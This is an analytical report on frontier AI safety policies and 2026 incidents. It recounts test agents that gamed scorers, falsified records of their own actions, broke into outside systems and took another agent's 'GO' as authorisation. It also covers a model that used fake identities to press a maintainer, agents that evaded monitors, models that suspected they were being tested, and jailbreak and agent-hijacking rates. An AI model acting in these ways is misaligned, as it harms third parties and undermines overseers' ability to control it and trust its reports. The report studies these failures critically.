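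Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions. If a report relies on the comparison with rivals, it must describe how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with theirs, how far that comparison affected the decision, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the industry's total risk. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also demand a review, though that review may stay private.

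The publication duty has produced a good deal of information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger of misaligned models alone and lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also records changes Anthropic had made since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological weapons.

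Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It was the fifth version in less than five months. The board approves each change in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the differences. But a policy that changes this often gives a rival or a government little assurance about what Anthropic will do in a year.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He also credits the company for admitting this before it had to break a promise. Both points seem right. The 2023 promise would have mattered most in the situation that Anthropic now cites as its reason for withdrawing it.

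### The Pentagon's comparison of two risks

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the Pentagon. In a passage on removing bureaucratic obstacles, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means, roughly, how reliably an AI system does what its users and designers intend.

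Unlike the exceptions in the companies' clauses, Hegseth's judgement is a general rule that applies without anyone having to show that China or another rival has fielded a less careful system. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. It lets officials under the Pentagon's chief technology officer waive requirements not set by statute. It also requires the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release.

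Progress reports go to senior officials, but the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to publish which requirements it waives or what its tests find. Some of this would have to stay secret, since a list of a weapon's faults would help an enemy, but Congress could still receive it in confidence. The strategy seems to be still in force as of December 2026. It also requires suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models, a provision that contributed to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

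Hegseth's comparison covers too many uses at once. If a chatbot that summarises personnel rules makes a mistake, someone can correct it the next day, and a year's delay would probably do more harm than the mistake. Delay is easier to justify for software that selects targets or checks for signs of an incoming nuclear attack, because a mistake there could kill people or start a war. A strategy that accounted for this danger could set the 30-day target for office software and allow much more time for these systems.

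### How long testing takes in practice

These documents set out what their authors may do. The best-known evidence of what happened in practice is a *Financial Times* report from 11 April 2025. Citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, the newspaper reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with months in the past. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025.

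OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also rejected a complaint that it often tested earlier versions of its models rather than the final ones, saying the versions were basically identical.

The newspaper's account has some independent support. When o3 came out, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time. This confirms only that outside testing was brief. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's own tests became worse as well as shorter, because outsiders do not know how much computing power and staff time went into them.

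OpenAI published its new Preparedness Framework four days after the newspaper's report, and The Decoder pointed out the timing. In the framework, OpenAI argued that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and so needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated evaluations. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, the model also goes through slower "deep dives", which can include work by human experts or trials in a biology laboratory.

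Automation can save time on questions that testers already know how to ask. A computer can put ten thousand virology questions to a model overnight and repeat the test for every new version. Automation is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of, like those that took two months to surface in GPT-4. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since users may later find better ways to draw them out. By that reasoning, more time to experiment should make the estimate more accurate.

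If a model stays below the warning levels in the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not dangerous enough to need a deep dive. An error in the automated tests could therefore prevent the slower deep dive that would have revealed it. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at recognising evaluations and exploiting loopholes in them, and a standard automated test is probably easier to recognise than a human expert who keeps changing approach. They also say that speed conflicts with safety because competition rewards companies that release models quickly, though this does not show how much testing any company has cut.

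In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. *MIT Technology Review* reported that it had previously employed 94 people. Congress created the office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work under realistic conditions, after complaints that the armed services were too easy on their own projects. The law requires the office to exist but does not set the size of its staff.

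Hegseth said the cuts to independent testing staff would remove duplication and save about $300 million a year, and the armed services still run their own tests. The order is poor evidence that rivalry reduces testing, because it came more than seven months before the AI strategy and did not rest on an argument about China. But it left the Pentagon with about half as many independent testers to warn of problems when it decided to adopt commercial models within 30 days.

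### What experts expect competition to do

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In this three-round Delphi study, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race for an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

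Competitive dynamics received an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the ranking. Experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from each risk. They did so once on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as before, and once on the assumption that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures:

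| Risk | Practices continue as before | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The rows can't be added up because they overlap. For example, a race could lead a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities. The threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low, since more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts. For competitive dynamics, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.0% to 21.6%.

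Experts rated only the risks they knew well, and people may specialise in a risk because they already think it is serious. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%. Some experts may have seen competitive dynamics as a cause of the harms they feared and named those harms instead.

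The experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, compared with a little over two fifths for dangerous capabilities and for weapons. This was the largest proportional fall in the table, even though competitive dynamics started lower than the other risks and, as Saeri and colleagues point out, higher risks have more room to fall. The experts apparently think that governments and companies can do something about racing.

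The study does not show what the experts had in mind. The researchers deliberately kept the descriptions of the measures short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary promises where another imagined strict laws. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action is not enough, because a developer that slows down puts only itself at a competitive disadvantage.

### The case for keeping up with less careful rivals

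Anthropic defends its new policy by citing the same collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops and its rivals do not, the most advanced models will come from companies that take fewer precautions. The careful developer will also have less influence on industry standards, less revenue for safety research and no frontier models of its own to study. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping the company's model training would not have helped anyone.

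The formal models of racing partly support this. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves little, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down alone can end up slightly worse off. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible commitment by one firm does lead others to slow down. On that view, Anthropic's original promise may have had some value as a signal, and withdrawing it has a downside that the company's argument leaves out.

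OpenAI's version of the argument is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If a terrorist can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model that is about as capable and as easy to obtain as ChatGPT, refusing the same help through ChatGPT prevents little. But a rival's failure to supervise its model does not make an unsupervised OpenAI model any safer, and the world then has two systems that could escape control instead of one. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against misaligned models, but the marginal-risk clause lets it relax either kind.

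The argument is more familiar to the Pentagon, since armies have always had to weigh a new weapon's faults against the danger of facing an enemy who already has it. It is strongest in wartime. In peacetime, a military gains little by fielding an unreliable system before its rival has one, and the system may cause an accident that the rival mistakes for an attack.

### When every developer can invoke the same clause

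A developer that defends lowering its standards to keep up with a rival assumes that it is the more careful of the two. Nearly every developer believes this about itself, and each can find some way in which a rival is worse. If they all lower their standards for this reason, the safeguards are lost and nobody gains a lead. In Tan's model, competitors also deploy sooner when each thinks itself more careful than the other.

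OpenAI's clause partly addresses this problem. If every developer adopted it, and all had comparable safeguards and accurate information, none could invoke it because nobody would meet the trigger. Developers could weaken their safeguards only after another developer had been careless, and they would still have to stay above that developer's level. This is better than having no lower limit, but one careless company could still lead the whole industry to weaken its safeguards to just above that company's level.

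Such a company is easy to find. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, and many are open-weight, so users can remove whatever safeguards they have. If this pattern continues, OpenAI can expect a rival with weak safeguards to match almost any dangerous capability within about a year of OpenAI's own models reaching it. OpenAI could then often claim that the trigger had occurred, and the limits on loosening its safeguards would depend mostly on the conditions that overall risk not rise and that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

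Poor information about rivals makes matters worse. Suppose that two developers both have safeguards worth 8 out of 10, but each sees only part of what the other does and scores it at 6. Each can then go down to 7 and still believe that it is the more careful of the two. If each continues to underrate the other by two points, it will score the other's 7 as a 5 and can go down to 6, and so on. Neither has acted in bad faith or broken the rule. OpenAI's promise to share information would slow this decline, but a rival with trade secrets to protect may not share its own. An independent body that compared both companies' safeguards could stop the decline at the first step.

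Anthropic's policy is less exposed to the spiral in one way, because the company's own plan is supposed to hold whatever others do. The policy does not require Anthropic to stay above its rivals when it argues from marginal risk, but the company must get approval from its board and the Trust and explain itself publicly. Hegseth's rule has neither kind of protection. Anyone can adopt it, and Chinese military planners can read the American memorandum and conclude that they too should accept imperfect alignment. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to become less careful after an opponent had been careless. If officials are at all similar, a public statement that speed matters more than reliability could create some of the danger it responds to.

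A clause could also make commitments stricter. Anthropic has promised to follow stricter standards if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If several companies made that promise, each company's caution would give the others a reason to be cautious. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

A recent decision by Anthropic may show whether restraint by one developer hands the lead to the others. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models until safety and security measures caught up. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which presents the size of AI's risks as something that developers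 and governments can change by their choices. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for frontier developers.

Anthropic's policy allowed this pause but did not require it, so the company can end it whenever it likes. Pausing general release also does not in itself stop training or internal deployment. The pause is still a useful test of the case for competition clauses. If OpenAI and Google respond by releasing models faster and win over Anthropic's customers, that case will look stronger. If they slow down too, or if Anthropic loses little business, it will be harder for the next developer to claim that it had no choice.

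## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and what it showed about testing

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on tests to detect when a model has become dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own by running programs.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. It ran the models without the protections in customers' versions to see their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

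According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, though some came from agents running the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. Checks tied to public release, such as the White House's voluntary testing framework, would probably have missed the research model.

No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some of these were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use could not give it access. The designers had not intended any task to be impossible. The agents seldom gave up.

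### How separate agents came to attack together

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their own chance of passing the test so they could run experiments for the group.

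Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they got each flag. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, and METR infers that this mattered more to them than stealing answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, but it also reports that many kept attacking for days after they had the correct flag, which fits METR's explanation better. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got the flags, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

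More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, although many had recognised that it was outside their task. A few refused. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission to damage real systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". It treated this post as authorisation, although no human had approved anything.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, saw limited internal data, and copied some private test data to a public page. They used accounts belonging to customers of other companies as staging posts. By 19 July, agents had taken full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers. By the CNAS definitions, this was far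 from a catastrophe because the companies' own security staff could deal with it.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

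In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to press a maintainer, someone who approves changes, to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI describes the margin between success and failure as narrow in several cases, because only the vigilance of individual people stopped the attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

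Mythos 5 did not have to break out to reach the internet, because AISI had given the agents access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need telling. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within the rules. This resembles OpenAI's impossible tasks, but it only partly explains the behaviour, since Mythos 5 sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

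### Why safer tests reveal less

Other developers have had similar accidents. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, then connected it to the internet by mistake. A testing error at Meta also gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents shared a lack of monitoring and that "you just don't test without monitoring."

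AISI has since promised to monitor its tests as they run and to allow internet access only when somebody can justify it. Testers can also seal off the test completely or leave the model's safeguards on. These precautions make sense, but they make good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Testers cannot see how an agent would use the internet if it has no access, and safeguards can hide what a model is able to do.

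In OpenAI's follow-up work, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when researchers ran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is good for customers, but a company that tested only this version might need a hundred times as many runs to find the problem.

Even safeguards that make agents a hundred times less likely to attack something may not be enough when a company runs many agents. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for this test. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack something without safeguards, that is 1,000 agents, and safeguards would still leave 10. Any one of those could post its discovery where the rest would find it.

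Most tests give each agent a separate task and score it individually, so they don't show what agents can do together. METR judged that this group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A developer could learn more about such groups by deliberately putting hundreds of agents in contact, but would need much stronger containment than OpenAI had in July.

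Cheating also prevents OpenAI from measuring how well the model could attack a real target. An agent might score high by using a trick, or low because it spent its time studying the scorer instead of attempting the task.

Some failures may appear only when a model is used for ordinary work. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model while it built new tests and improved the model's training. This is an example of the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe, and a reason to keep testing during internal deployment.

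### What OpenAI's monitors missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and others getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. They worked out that agents were exchanging messages through an internal system, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

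In early July the agents' activity crashed that system. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

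Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company has also used the incident to improve its monitoring, so this estimate is a poor guide to how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar kind of attack.

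METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported further gaps in October. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood, spent three weeks testing the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for successful work, had no monitoring when they began. OpenAI wrote in August that it was monitoring many of its frontier training runs before the July incident. The two accounts may refer to different systems, but according to both, some training runs were not monitored.

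The agents seem to have learned some of their bad behaviour in training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common as the run went on. In at least one case, training rewarded an agent for copying an answer it was not supposed to see. Researchers could have found the problem weeks before the model was tested on ExploitGym if they had watched these runs closely.

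A clean safety record therefore means little unless the developer says which runs it monitored. The records may also be unreliable, because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined. These were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, and METR could still see the agents setting them up. But it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification. The transcripts were so numerous and so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

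Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less useful. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

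### Models that suspect a test

According to the December report, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests that it might be undergoing an alignment evaluation. The figure counts every case in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not it decided that it was being tested.

Suspicion of this kind can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only about 2% of them. If it is suspicious in just 10% of ordinary work, it will misbehave there about 27% of the time. Running more tests would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

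Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret for this reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if it carries over to ordinary use. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

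The July incident shows that suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. A developer might be tempted to excuse the attacks because a model that believes its victims are fictional may not intend harm.

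The same experiments weaken the excuse that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The claim of simulation may have been a justification more than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

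Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated exercise, but more often mentioned that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Researchers could try to settle the question by looking only at runs in which the model shows no suspicion. But if the model mentions being tested in 96% of runs, a thousand runs would leave just 40 to study, and in some of those the model might still suspect a test without saying so.

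### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and introduced a rule requiring its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after being detected. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message.

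These measures did not prevent another failure. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This response was much stricter than in June, when staff had let the agents continue. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that the security work was causing significant costs and delays, yet it paused again without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But a pause of less than two weeks is far from the kind of restraint that might make a company fall behind its rivals.

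On 18 November OpenAI published new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rules, adds that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is probably more valuable, because the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act, and in June the staff on call knew about the agents' messages and decided not to stop them.

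OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. It requires a review before staff can use a model that has been in research, and another before release. The idea of a safety case comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

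A safety case can be more useful than a list of test scores because the developer must explain why the scores support its conclusion. Reviewers can then ask which runs had monitors, or how often the model suspected it was being tested. But a safety case does not make up for missing evidence if the developer cannot answer these questions well.

### Outside assessors and their limits

METR's investigation of the break-in went further than most outside reviews. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the researchers back to see more data. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

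The investigation still worked within limits that OpenAI had agreed to or set. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own computers. Its scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The researchers could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR wrote that the report disclosed any removal important to its conclusions. It also admitted that, while drafting, it had considered that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a full inquiry into causes would take weeks or months.

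Both companies have since given outside evaluators a more permanent role. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

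Embedded assessors can look at training runs and internal deployment, where the July failures began. They are also more likely to notice things the company has not thought to ask about. But the company has to agree to their presence, and it helps decide what they examine. If assessors have no power to stop a run, they have to persuade the developer or wait until they can publish their findings.

### The dismissals and the California lawsuit

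Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, which is partly why a dispute at OpenAI attracted so much attention. On 9 October the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

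The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

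The public evidence is not enough to show which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, especially about weaknesses in its security. But if employees are unsure what they may tell an assessor, they will probably say less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. That uncertainty would be reduced if the company and its assessors agreed written rules in advance on what employees may share.

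California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The 27 June alert could help the state, since staff had by then linked the agents' messages to the test. In OpenAI's favour, the agents used previously unknown flaws, and the company had tested its containment beforehand.

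The European Commission was also reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. Legal action gives developers a financial reason to watch their tests more closely, but unless the law requires them to report incidents, they may also publish fewer admissions that could be used in court. Much of what the public knows about the June alert comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

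## The claim that an AI catastrophe is likeliest to begin in China

Bill Drexel, then at CNAS, began arguing in 2023 that an AI catastrophe is most likely to begin in China. He and Kelley made the case that year in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. A year later, the CNAS framework by Drexel and Withers called the "outsized likelihood" of a catastrophe originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of AI risk. California can sue OpenAI after an accident, but no American court or regulator has much power over a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou.

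### Haste, censorship and mishandled crises

The argument starts with China's haste to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Drexel and Kelley expect a challenger to take more risks than the country it is trying to overtake. They compare China's push with its earlier campaigns that put speed first, above all the Great Leap Forward, in which about 30 million people starved. They also cite a 2022 survey in which nearly four out of five Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said the real concern was what produced this optimism, which was not dangerous by itself.

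Drexel and Kelley attribute part of this risk to censorship. The Chinese government suppresses news of accidents to protect itself from criticism, so the public cannot demand reform and officials are under little pressure to learn. They call the result "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the government promised reforms but also buried the wreckage.

The claim also rests on how China handles a crisis once it has begun. Local officials risk their careers by reporting bad news, so they tend to hide it while the problem is still small. China covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and the disease went on to kill 774 people worldwide. In January 2020, seven million people had left Wuhan by the time the government acknowledged that COVID-19 could spread between humans.

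Haste and forgotten lessons make accidents more likely, and cover-ups make them worse. CNAS defines a catastrophe partly by whether the state at first fails to manage it, so a country that handles crises badly could have more catastrophes without having more accidents. Suppose American developers have three serious accidents for every Chinese one, but 1 in 20 Chinese accidents becomes a catastrophe, compared with 1 in 100 American ones. Five out of every eight catastrophes would then begin in China. If the Chinese figure were 1 in 50, most would begin in the United States. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so the claim depends heavily on how well the older disasters predict them.

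### The Chernobyl comparison

Drexel and Kelley open with the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, an obscure Soviet power station, which was the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War. A flawed reactor design and a series of operator mistakes caused it while most of the world was worrying about missiles. They warn that the rivalry over military AI could similarly distract governments from ordinary accidents.

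The history fits their points about secrecy well. In 1983, Soviet engineers found a dangerous flaw in the control rods of a Lithuanian reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's. They did not fix it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. After the explosion, the first public alarm came from a Swedish nuclear plant, whose detectors picked up the fallout before the Soviet government announced anything.

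Chernobyl is much weaker evidence about haste, because the Soviet Union was not racing anyone with that reactor. It is also a single case. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), the only other nuclear accident to reach the top of the international severity scale was at Fukushima, in democratic Japan. The deadliest chemical accident, at Bhopal in 1984, happened in democratic India at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Authoritarian secrecy can turn an accident into a catastrophe, but Fukushima and Bhopal show that catastrophes can also happen without it.

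That CNAS article instead uses Chernobyl to warn that one disaster could turn the public against AI. It cites a statistical analysis linking the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. This somewhat supports the idea that open societies react to accidents, but abandoning a technology doesn't show that they have learned to run it safely.

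### Whether the description of China still holds

Some of the secrecy persists. Caixin Global's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026) quotes an official at the Ministry of Emergency Management who said that local authorities frequently withhold their findings, but that the national government routinely publishes its own reports on major accidents in full. National investigators would probably handle an accident at a leading AI company, but it would also be politically sensitive, so it is hard to say whether the government would publish the full report.

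The claim that China ignores AI risk looks weaker. In the week the *Foreign Affairs* article appeared, a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping called for officials to assess AI's potential risks (Associated Press, *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures*, 2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a paper on catastrophic risk by Gao Wen, the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. Kelley asked in the interview whether such statements were just for show. Evidence about what Chinese developers build and test is therefore more useful than them.

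### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last of them jointly with the UK AI Security Institute.

| Chinese models | Report | Ability compared with American models | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Answered 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak, against 8% |
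| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% on a set of hacking problems, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | No results |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Mixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, against 28.5 | Did not stop attempts at hacking |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Under a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions to divert agents from their users' tasks. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American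 ones to follow them. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

Later results show that at least one Chinese developer had narrowed the gap in some safeguards within a year. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the Beijing company's model. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that required it to build a working attack without an openly criminal purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

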